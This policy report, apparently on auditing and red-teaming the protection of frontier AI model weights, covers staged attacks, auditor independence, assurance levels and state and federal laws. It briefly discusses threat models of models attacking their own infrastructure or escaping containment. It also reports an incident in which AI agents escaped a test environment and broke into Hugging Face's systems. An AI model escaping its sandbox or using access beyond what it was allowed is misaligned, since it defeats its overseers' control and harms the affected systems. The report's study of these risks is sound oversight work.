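The tainted test in 2003 took place too long before the break-in to explain it. But the break-in does show a limit of announced assaults, which is that guards who expect an attack don't have to decide whether a noise is maintenance work. A covert test would have made them decide. A routine equipment check, which is part of any conformity audit, should have found the broken camera months earlier.

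DOE then sent inspectors to examine the site's whole security organisation, partly through a written test of the guards' knowledge. The night before the test, an inspector found a copy in a patrol car. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) reports that the inspectors had sent the test to the company that operated the site so that it could check the questions for accuracy. The operator forwarded it to the guard company, whose supervisors distributed it, with the answers, as training material.

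The guard company's staff said nobody had meant to cheat, which the inspector general found hard to believe. A federal security official at the site had also received the test for comment but thought reviewing it was not his job, so the contractors were left to review a test of their own performance. Somebody inside a frontier developer will similarly have to help testers avoid damaging its systems. The bank schemes deal with this by keeping the control team small and separate from the defenders.

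### What a failed attack proves

Suppose the testers stay within an honest and realistic scenario and still fail to steal the weights. The developer might have excellent defences, or it might have been lucky. The formula used earlier for an auditor's clean sample also gives the 95% upper bound on an attack's chance of success after n independent attacks have failed:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The results are much less comforting here because staged attacks are so few.

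| Independent attacks, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

A single failed attack is weak evidence that the weights are secure. If similar attackers each had a 30% chance of success, one attempt would fail 70% of the time, while ten independent attempts would all fail only about 3% of the time.

A successful staged attack proves that a weakness exists, even if the defenses held in every earlier test. Staged attacks are therefore much better at finding weaknesses than at certifying that there are none. The developer may still question how realistic the test was, and an attack that began with an employee's account proves a weakness only against attackers who can get such an account.

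Evidence from the nuclear exercises accumulates slowly. For a plant that won both of its exercises in 2025, the upper bound on its chance of losing is 78%, even if the two exercises were independent. At two exercises every three years, a plant would need nearly 90 years to complete 59. Across all sites, two losses in 33 exercises give an average loss rate of 6%, with an upper bound of about 18%. That average is useful to the NRC, but it could hide a few plants that would lose most of the time.

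Cost also limits the number of attacks. A live test at Y-12 cost between $50,000 and $85,000 at the time of the 2003 exercise, so 59 of them would have cost roughly $3 million to $5 million. Y-12 kept costs down by simulating many attacks on a computer and acting out only some of them, but the simulations were only as accurate as their assumptions about the site.

The formula also assumes that the attacks are independent and that the defences stay the same between them. If the same team tries the same route ten times, it may fail each time for the same reason, while another team might succeed on its first attempt. If a developer rebuilds its storage system after the ninth of ten attacks, only the tenth result applies to the new system.

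### Learning more from each attack

Testers can get stronger evidence from the same number of attempts by starting some of them partway in. Suppose a thief has to get through two layers of defence, and the developer can run 20 test attacks. If all 20 start from outside and fail, the upper bound on the chance of theft is about 14%. Now suppose ten attacks start outside the first layer and ten just inside it, and each layer stops all ten attacks against it.

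Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances of getting through the two layers. The probability that all 20 attacks fail is (1 − p₁)^10 × (1 − p₂)^10, and the chance of a theft is p₁ × p₂. If the probability of 20 failures must be at least 5%, p₁ × p₂ is highest when both chances are about 14%. Their product is then about 2%, so splitting the attacks between the layers lowers the upper bound on the chance of a theft from 14% to 2%.

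This works only if the testers who start inside have everything a real thief would have at that point. A thief who got through the first layer with an administrator's account might find the second layer already open. If the testers start with an ordinary account, they will underestimate the danger. The 2% figure, unlike the 14% figure, therefore depends on a judgement about what the thief would likely have after getting through the first layer.

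Besides whether they got the file, testers can record how far they got, when the defenders first noticed them, and how long the defenders took to shut them out. If a developer's testers needed two months to reach the storage system and were noticed on the second day, that developer is in a better position than one whose testers reached it unnoticed but ran out of time. The formula would count each test as one failed attack.

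### Who could attack a frontier developer

All these bounds apply only to attackers like the testers. RAND's OC4 class, which covers the standard operations of leading state hacking organisations, involves 100 specialists working for a year, or about 5,200 person-weeks. Ten testers working for 12 weeks would put in 120 person-weeks, about 2% of that effort. For OC5, the gap is at least ten times larger.

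A state differs from a testing company in more than effort. It may have access it built up long before the operation began, and it can break laws that bind the company. Private testers can't bribe or threaten a developer's employees, and it would be wrong to let them try. The developer could instead ask a trusted employee to play a recruited insider, and give the testers that employee's access. This would show what a bribed insider could do, but not how many employees would accept a bribe.

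Governments employ people who know more about how states attack, so their testers could probably imitate a leading state better than a private company can. Mitch and colleagues include government penetration testing in their mandatory regime, and suggest wider access to government testers for developers who cooperate voluntarily. Government testers may still hold back their best methods, since using one in a test risks revealing it. If they failed to break in, that would be good evidence that the developer's security can withstand standard state operations, but weaker evidence that it can withstand a top-priority one.

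The nuclear programme offers a compromise, in which military advisers help design the attacks and supervise the team that carries them out. For model weights, government specialists could write the scenarios and decide what access a state attacker would probably start with, and private testers would then attack from that position. But if the government cannot tell the company why it chose that starting point, the company may reasonably doubt that the scenario is realistic.

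Testers also lack a common standard. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked possible projects. They placed specifications for "top-tier" red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness, though not among the ten most important projects. The specifications would cover both AI systems and their supporting infrastructure, and would match the tests to particular adversaries. Without such specifications, one developer could hire two people for a fortnight and another a large team for months, and both could truthfully say that outside experts had failed to steal their weights.

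Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to frontier developers and governments. The paper discloses that this recommendation could expand Irregular's market. RAND sent the disclosure to independent peer reviewers and asked them to look for signs of bias. The conflict doesn't change the fact that there is no standard, but it is a reason for someone without a commercial interest to help write the specifications.

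A useful specification would state the attacker class, the starting access, the systems included, the time allowed and who knew about the test. It would also define what counts as theft, such as getting a dummy file to a computer outside the company. Readers could then see which attackers the result applies to, even if the details of the attack stayed secret. The NRC already publishes totals from its exercises while withholding the weaknesses found.

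### Exercises with the defenders and repeated checks

A developer could also adopt the purple team exercises that banks hold at the end of a covert test. The testers would repeat each step while the security team watched its own alarms and adjusted them. This is a quick way to improve the defences, but it does not test them again, because the defenders know what to look for. To find out whether the changes worked, the developer would need another covert attack, preferably by different people.

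Some checks can run continuously. For example, a program could try every night to send a harmless file out of the storage system and confirm that the limit on outgoing data blocks it. If the limit held every night for a year, the formula would give an upper bound of 0.8% on the chance that this one safeguard fails against this one simple attempt, but a thief would try something else. Continuous checks are most useful for noticing when a safeguard has stopped working.

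Developers also have to consider attacks that begin with the model itself. The same experts ranked threat modelling for "AI self-attacks" fifth for cost-effectiveness. This work involves studying how an advanced AI system might attack the infrastructure it runs on, and building tools to test for such attacks. The system would start inside the developer's network, perhaps with permission to run code, while an outside thief would first have to get in. A test of whether a model can escape might reveal weak internal barriers that a thief could also use, but it would not show whether an outsider could enter the building or recruit an engineer. A developer that reports that it has contained its own models has tested its defences against a different attacker from the one that RAND's security levels describe.

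## Who audits, who pays and what the auditor may see

An auditor who finds a weakness also has to be willing to report it. Auditors are less likely to be willing if the organisation they are auditing chose them, pays their fee and decides whether to hire them again next year. Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from audits of factory pollution.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Private firms audited the emissions of industrial plants, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Under this system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, although true emissions were typically higher.

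The experiment changed four things for some of the plants:

- **Random assignment.** The plant no longer chose its auditor, so an auditor could not win clients by being lenient.
- **Central payment.** The fee came from a common pool, so the plant could not threaten to withhold it.
- **Repeat checks.** Somebody else measured some of the same emissions again, which could expose a false reading.
- **Accuracy bonuses.** Auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

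Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that were over the limit. The plants in turn reduced their emissions. This last result is the most valuable, because better reports alone would not have made the air cleaner.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so their experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might account for nearly all of the effect or very little of it. Some of the changes also depend on others. For example, paying a bonus for accuracy requires some way to find out which readings were accurate. An overseer who adopted only the central payment would have no evidence from this experiment that it works alone.

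The experiment also compared two kinds of audit, so it does not show how much either achieves compared with no audit. But it suggests that anyone judging audits by their past results should ask who chose and paid the auditors.

An overseer could apply all four changes to audits of AI developers, but the repeat checks would be harder. A second auditor can easily test the same thirty accounts and compare the results. But if the first auditor had to judge whether a limit on outgoing data was strict enough, an honest second auditor might disagree. A bonus for agreement would then reward auditors for guessing what others will say.

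### Paying for audits of AI developers

Frontier developers currently choose most of their assessors themselves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that assessments are usually done under confidential contracts that each developer negotiates separately. Company payments and philanthropy fund most of the work. Assessors also depend on the developer for access to its next model, so even those who charge nothing have a reason to avoid offending it.

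Brundage and colleagues want fees that do not depend on the findings, but they recognise that an auditor might still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh. They also want auditors to avoid relying on any one client for a material share of their revenue. Other industries often set the threshold for a material share at 10% or 15%. An auditor with equal fees from every client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and there may be only about ten frontier developers in the world. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI auditors may need a higher threshold, or substantial business from other kinds of company.

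They list several other possible sources of money:

- insurers
- a pool run by a regulator
- a levy on the industry
- business customers in regulated or high-stakes sectors

Insurers have a financial reason to want an accurate estimate of risk. But an insurer cares mainly about the losses it would have to pay for, and much of the harm from stolen weights might fall on people with no claim against the developer. A levy on developers avoids this problem. If ten developers each paid $1 million a year, the levy could fund an audit of a few months for each of them at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. Someone would still have to assign the auditors, and if the developers controlled that decision, the old conflict of interest would return.

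Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular payment model, because there is little evidence about which works best, but they call for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

Personal investments create a similar conflict. Many people who understand frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it, and private shares are hard to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but let other team members take part if they disclose their holdings. They also favour cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. A recent employee who could not lead an audit might still advise on a narrow technical question.

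### Internal auditors

A developer can also employ its own auditors, in a department separate from the teams they examine. Brundage and colleagues accept that such a department can have some independence from product teams, but do not think it can give outsiders credible assurance. The developer would choose these auditors and pay their salaries, much as plants in the control group of the Gujarat experiment chose and paid their auditors.

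Internal auditors have advantages, though. They are present all year, they know where old copies of the weights are likely to be, and they don't need to send sensitive documents to another company. They can also repeat a check the day after a repair. They have less reason to protect the people they are examining if their reports go to the board of directors instead of the head of security.

The value of an internal audit depends on who needs the findings. A board that wants to find its company's weaknesses may learn more from a good internal audit than from a short visit by outsiders. A government that suspects the board of spending too little on security learns much less, because the board controls the internal audit department's budget and can keep its reports private. An outside auditor can repeat a sample of the internal work and, if the results match, rely more on the rest.

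### Four levels of confidence

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep, secure access to non-public information. Security is one of four areas in their proposal, alongside deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

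They propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to describe how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the findings support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, through an interface that returns its outputs; some internal documents; written statements and interviews with key staff | No glaring problem in what the auditor examined; much depends on the company's word |
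| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Parts of the models' inner workings; security documents; computing records; past incidents; staff from several departments | Can reveal negligence and gaps between policy and practice; assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and any system, process or decision the auditor wants to examine | Can reveal most concealment, but perhaps not tampering with the monitoring itself |
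| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware tests and inspections at short notice | Can reveal deliberate deception even by a company with large resources |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Its cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. In January 2026 it described AAL-1 as immediately achievable and projected that AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of the year. It also projected that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

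RAND's security levels describe the attacker that a developer's defences should stop, while an assurance level (AAL) describes how far to trust the auditor's conclusion, which may be unfavourable. An auditor who spent two years inside a company at AAL-3 could report with high confidence that its weights have only SL2 protection. Another auditor could spend three weeks at AAL-1 and report no sign that a company falls short of SL4. The second company might have the weaker defences, even though its report sounds better.

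Suppose that a developer claims to meet SL3 and that, before any audit, the claim has a 50% chance of being true. A brief audit passes 95% of the developers that really meet the level and 60% of those that don't. If the developer passes, the chance that its claim is true rises to about 61%:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.61

If a more thorough audit passes only 10% of the developers that fall short, the same calculation gives about 90%, even though the developer's defences are the same.

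### Weights and the lower levels

AAL-1 is a weak minimum for protecting weights. Its main technical evidence comes from querying a model through an interface, which doesn't reveal who can copy the weight files. The auditor learns about those files largely from documents, interviews and the company's own statements. AAL-2 is the first level at which Brundage and colleagues expect an audit to detect basic failures of security controls.

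They warn against judging a whole company by its public service alone, and a SOC 2 report can leave the same gap. They count at least two frontier AI companies that have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and think there have probably been others. It is also a mistake to examine only the best-known model, because a developer may have research models, versions adapted for particular customers, and weights in a data centre that a customer controls.

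The authors therefore want auditors to examine the company as a whole, including its records of computing use. Auditors can use these records, as they can the comparison of training logs with the model inventory, to find weights that nobody has listed. But somebody who carries weights out of a data centre on a USB stick uses almost no computing power, so they would leave no trace in these records. Brundage and colleagues use the same example to explain why auditors can rarely be sure they have seen everything that matters.

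Many auditors are already qualified to assess conventional security, including those who write SOC 2 reports. A developer could hire one of them separately, as long as the lead AI auditor gets the results. Otherwise, a penetration tester might find a weak server without knowing that it holds a checkpoint, and the AI auditor, who knows about the checkpoint, would not hear about the weakness.

### The auditor as a route for theft

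Giving an auditor permission to read the weights adds one more person whom a thief can bribe, threaten or hack. Even an auditor who has only a network plan and a list of unfixed flaws may be nearly as useful to a thief, because those documents show where to attack.

Thieves already exploit the access that companies give to trusted outsiders. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes an attack in August 2025 in which hackers stole login tokens from Drift, a chatbot made by the software company Salesloft. Drift had permission to connect to its customers' Salesforce accounts, where many companies store data about their own clients, and the hackers used the tokens to take large volumes of that data. In another case, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023 without restricting what they could do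 with the files, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, after three workshops. They consulted 39 experts. A matrix in the report rates how much each kind of access adds to eight kinds of risk. "High" means the access is a primary means of attack, "medium" that it makes the attack meaningfully easier, and "low" that it contributes little. The table shows the four risks most relevant to an audit of weight protection. A dash means the matrix gives no rating.

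| What the outsider can reach | Theft of the model | Accidental exposure | Stolen login details | Access that outlasts the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs, through queries | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, read only | High | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals, with power to change them | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Settings | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
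| Training data | – | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools and systems | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The ratings are indicative, as Hurel and colleagues acknowledge, and some are debatable. The matrix has no rating for read-only access that outlasts an audit, even though a thief could use a forgotten account with such access to copy the weights. Google supported the project and, like any developer, has an interest in how much access outsiders receive. Hurel and colleagues found some risk in every kind of access, but they recommend protection suited to each kind and do not conclude that developers should refuse access.

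They also had in mind a different kind of examination, in which outsiders test what a model can do and how it behaves, and sometimes need to see inside it. A security auditor usually needs what is in the bottom row of the table, which covers servers and networks, and may never need to read the weights. For example, an auditor can try an unauthorised account or send out a dummy file without reading them. Being unable to show anyone the weights is therefore a poor reason for a developer to refuse a security audit. Refusing to hand over a complete network plan is easier to justify.

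### Keeping the auditor's knowledge safe

The simplest protection is to keep sensitive material at the developer's site. Auditors can read the network plan in a monitored room, on the developer's computers, and take away only their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also suggest dividing the work so that no single auditor sees everything. One person might examine the building while another examines the login system. This reduces the damage a bribed auditor can do, but it also makes it harder to notice that a weak door leads to a weak server. The lead auditor will therefore probably need to see more than the rest of the team.

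Hurel and colleagues list further measures, including security screening of the auditors, hardware security keys, logs of each session and accounts that expire automatically. They would also check the auditing firm's own security before it receives access. This check matters most for firms that keep copies of their findings. If a developer wants SL3 protection but its auditor stores a detailed list of the developer's weaknesses on systems that only stop amateurs, a criminal gang will find it easier to attack the auditor than the developer.

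Such an attack is more attractive when one auditor serves many developers. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance per year of having their network plans stolen, and an auditor with copies of all five plans also has a 2% chance, independent of the others. The auditor roughly doubles each developer's risk, to about 4%, and creates a 2% chance per year that a single break-in exposes all five plans. Without the auditor, all five plans would almost never be stolen in the same year. Most of this added risk disappears if the auditor keeps no copies after each visit.

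Technical methods could eventually reduce what auditors need to see. In one pilot, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used secure hardware to run an evaluation in which each side kept its information private from the other. Brundage and colleagues note that such trials have so far used only small models not in commercial service. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic way to prove that a statement about private data is true without revealing the data. A developer could in principle prove that every account in a record belongs to an approved employee without showing the names, but the proof would not show whether the record was complete.

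### How much access an audit needs

An auditor can sometimes compensate for limited access with more tests or more computing power, though developers and auditors tend to argue about access alone. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured these trade-offs in three kinds of audit. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of a model's inner workings the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was.

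- **Fairness.** The auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries and more computing power helped more than deeper access.
- **Manipulation.** The auditor had to work out whether the developer had reported a model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. Access to the inner workings was decisive.
- **Lies.** The auditor judged whether a language model's answer was a lie. The first hidden layer that the auditor could see, meaning one stage of the model's internal calculations, was crucial, and further layers added little. More access did not always help with kinds of lie that the auditor had not met in training, while more computing power did.

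The results suggest that developers and auditors have some room to bargain, but how much depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. The fairness and manipulation audits used small models built for the experiment, and other auditing methods might do better with the same resources. None of the three audits examined how a company protects its weights.

Security audits involve a similar trade-off. In the earlier example of 1,000 accounts, the developer could refuse access to the full settings and pay for several hundred random tests instead. But no number of tests on the listed accounts would reveal a copy of the weights on a server missing from the inventory. To find that copy, the auditor needs permission to look beyond what the developer has chosen to show, much as the auditor in the manipulation experiment needed it.

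Outside researchers had only narrow access in a recent investigation at OpenAI. After the company's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only external investigation. The researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. Such limits may be reasonable while a company is still dealing with an incident, but they mean the findings cover only those seven questions.

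Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors assume the worst when a developer refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors sometimes do. Such a refusal would count against the developer in the report. For this to be fair, someone independent has to decide whether the reason was good, since some requests would put the weights at risk.

### Too few assessors

All these safeguards are easier to apply when there are many auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations specialising in frontier AI safety assessment have only a few hundred full-time staff in total. They estimate that METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, has 21 to 50 staff, and that Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, has 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute is larger, with more than 100 technical staff. Most of these people study what models do, so probably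 even fewer can judge how well a developer protects its weights.

A shortage of auditors makes random assignment less useful. If only two firms can do the work, a developer that dislikes one has an even chance of getting the other, and both firms know they will work with the same clients again. Strict rules on conflicts of interest would leave even fewer eligible firms. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills, and letting people without full credentials do limited parts of an audit.

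Fear of lawsuits may also lead some auditors to avoid the riskiest systems, where their work is most needed. An auditor is usually much smaller than the developer, which could sue over an unfavourable report that hurt its share price. The authors favour limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised practice, provided victims of a bad audit can still sue someone.

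The shortage also means that the people who write the standards often work for firms that sell assessments. Irregular, for example, sells audits and red-teaming. Three of its staff co-wrote the expert ranking by Gekker and colleagues, which placed protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance. According to the ranking's disclosure statement, Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop behind it, and two of the three staff members are co-founders who own part of the company.

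The disclosure is unusually frank, and the recommendation may well be right. Experts from outside the company decided the ranking, and someone who has spent years breaking into AI companies' systems knows things that a neutral official does not. But a standard written by such firms might require the methods they sell. A standards body could guard against this by taking technical advice from them while leaving the final decision to people with no commercial interest in it.

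Many of the proposals also involve the same people. Five of the experts whom Hurel and colleagues thank for their help co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, and the same list includes a co-founder of Irregular who co-wrote the expert ranking. *Frontier AI Auditing* also has authors from METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, which could all gain from more demand for assessments. None of this proves bias, but these papers are not fully independent sources when they agree.

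Brundage and colleagues want a separate body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States. It could give a second auditor the same access as the first and compare their findings, much like the repeat checks in Gujarat. It could also withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Its board would include many people from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

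### Publishing the findings

If an audit stays secret, customers, governments and rival developers cannot act on it. A developer could also commission three audits and mention only the best. But a full report on weaknesses would help anyone who wants to steal the weights, and Hurel and colleagues rate the accidental exposure of test results as a high risk in their matrix. Brundage and colleagues add that bad publicity can lead developers to hide problems and assessors to soften their conclusions.

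One proposal is to give different readers different versions of the audit report. The board, senior executives and in some cases regulators would receive the whole report, while other employees and government bodies could get one with a few parts removed. The public would get a summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. An arbitrator or a standards body would settle disputes about what to remove.

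Even a short summary can help a thief choose a target. Suppose a criminal group can make only one attempt against one of ten developers. An attack has a 5% chance of success against nine of them and a 50% chance against the tenth. If the group chooses at random, its chance of success is 9.5%. If published ratings show which developer is weakest, its chance rises to 50%.

This is a good argument for delaying publication, but not for permanent secrecy. Capable attackers may find the weak developer anyway, and the developer has less reason to improve if the finding stays secret. An overseer could give the developer a fixed period to make repairs, have the auditor check them, and then publish the original finding and how long the repairs took. The deadline would need to be firm, because a developer that could delay publication until it had fixed everything might delay it indefinitely.

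The choice of what to remove matters as much as the timing. A thief could use the location of an unprotected server, but an admission that the auditor could not examine the main training cluster is mostly useful to people deciding whether to trust the audit. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, which is a much broader power than security requires. In a better arrangement, METR read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document and then commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

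## What laws and developers' own policies now require

Several laws require frontier developers to explain publicly how they protect their weights. Few of them require an outsider to check those protections, and none of the American state laws requires anyone to test them by attempting an attack. Some developers have promised more in their own policies, but they can change those policies.

Three state laws with much of the same wording require large developers to publish a *frontier AI framework*, which describes how the developer manages catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the main duties in Illinois's SB 315 begin in January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists cybersecurity for model weights among the topics a framework must address.

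The table compares these laws with two California laws about auditors, an EU code of practice, a US defence act, a bill in Congress and a voluntary accord.

| Instrument | Does it cover weight security? | Who checks, and on what evidence? | Does it require a staged attack? | What does the public see? | What does failure cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law, main duties from 2028) | Yes | An auditor the developer hires every year, using the materials reasonably needed | No | The framework, a summary of the audit and a redacted report | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
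| California SB 53 (law) | Yes | No compulsory auditor; the attorney general can sue | No | The framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (law, from 2027) | Yes | No compulsory auditor; the attorney general can sue | No | The framework | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (laws) | Not specifically | Auditors that the state designates or registers, if a developer chooses to hire one | No | Under SB 813, the criteria for auditors | Under SB 813, an auditor can lose its designation |
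| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter (voluntary route to meeting a legal duty) | Yes | The developer, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office | Yes, or an equivalent safeguard | Summaries, where needed to manage the risks | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US defence authorisation act for 2026, section 1513 (law) | Yes, for AI the Pentagon acquires | The Pentagon decides in its own framework | Not in the act itself | The Pentagon decides | Depends on the contract |
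| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes | A yearly auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Not in the bill itself | Summaries and redacted reports | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Not expressly | An outside auditor or evaluator | No | No promise to publish | No legal penalty |

### The Illinois audit

Illinois was the first US state to require a third-party audit of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the requirement was dropped from the RAISE Act after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

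These details come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature in July 2026. The audit applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Their frameworks must describe how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. That phrase should cover the weights of a closed model that customers already use, since they remain unreleased, but a developer might argue that it covers only models not yet on sale.

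Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the findings. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on site and take no notes or copies. The two could disagree about what counts as "materials." For example, an auditor who receives only documents could read a list of thirty employees approved to open the weights, but couldn't compare it with the accounts on the storage system.

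The auditor's report states whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. They can request another version, but that may also be redacted. An official could therefore have to decide whether to sue over a security failure when the developer has redacted the description of it.

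Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from documenting processes to demonstrating that they work as intended. This improves on self-attestation because someone outside the company will check whether the promised safeguards exist, although the developer decides which safeguards to promise.

### Complying without a test

Suppose a developer's framework says that the company encrypts its weights, lets thirty named employees read them and reviews the list of those employees every quarter. It also says that outside experts assess catastrophic risks by testing what the models can do, but it doesn't mention tests of the company's networks or buildings.

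The auditor reads the framework, confirms that there are thirty accounts, checks the records of the quarterly reviews and interviews the security team. Everything matches, so the auditor reports substantial compliance, and the developer publishes the report. The developer appears to have met its duty on weight security in full, although nobody has tested the protection by trying to steal the weights.

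Some parts of the law might lead to a more demanding audit. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess whether its safeguards against catastrophic risks are effective, and how it incorporates national and international standards. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. If staged attacks became an accepted part of such audits, a developer would find it harder to leave them out. But the law requires the developer to describe its approach and does not set a minimum. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the auditor checks compliance with the act's framework requirements.

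The law also gives developers a reason to promise less, because it penalises large developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks. A large developer can be fined for skipping a yearly attack by outside testers only if it promised one. Claiming to stop a particular kind of attacker is also risky, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about a framework. "We restrict access to our weights" is therefore safer to publish than "we can stop a crime syndicate". The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which should protect a developer that had some evidence for the stronger claim.

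The fines are small for companies this large. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue threshold for the audit requirement. That roughly equals the lowest price Brundage and colleagues estimated for an audit at their second assurance level, so a developer might save little or nothing by skipping its first audit, but would not lose much either. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

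Only the state can sue a developer under these provisions. Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois and New York laws rule out private lawsuits for violations, and that only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under California's law.

### Thefts that developers may not have to report

The Illinois law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. Unauthorised access to or removal of the weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under that definition, a developer could discover that a foreign intelligence service had copied a model and used it quietly, yet have no duty to report the theft.

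California's law has a similar limit. Goyal and colleagues note that it did not require a report when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. No weights were stolen in that incident, but it shows how much a narrow definition can leave out.

The FRONTIER Act would remove the condition about injury, so any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count. The EU code also treats the removal of weights as a serious incident and gives signatories five days to report it. Few thefts are known, so a single unreported one would distort the record that people use to judge audits.

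### Auditors nobody has to hire

California set rules for auditors in September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating auditors as *independent verification organizations* (IVOs). The agency must consider an auditor's technical skill and independence from the companies it assesses.

The agency's procedures must also cover when to suspend or remove an auditor, and the agency must consider lapses in the auditor's own cybersecurity as one of the grounds. But the designation concerns expertise in the risks an AI system poses, so a firm that is good at finding dangerous behaviour in models might qualify without being able to judge a data centre's defences.

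A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. It became law on the same day as SB 813, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

SB 813 states that developers don't have to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, but it gives them a possible legal reason to do so. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. This seems wiser than the Ohio law that shields businesses with the right controls, because a court can still consider whether the safeguards were good enough.

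Virginia has taken a smaller step. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a new law there requires officials to evaluate whether a system of IVOs would be feasible and what effect it would have.

### A federal bill that asks whether the framework is adequate

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have outsiders judge both the developer's framework and the developer's compliance with it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bipartisan bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to committees, so it creates no duties yet.

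The bill's first check closely resembles the Illinois audit. It would apply to developers that had more than $50 million in revenue over three years and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. The auditor would have a clearer right of access to "records, personnel, systems", so a developer could not easily limit the audit to documents. The bill also refers to "nonpublic" weights, which avoids the ambiguity of "unreleased".

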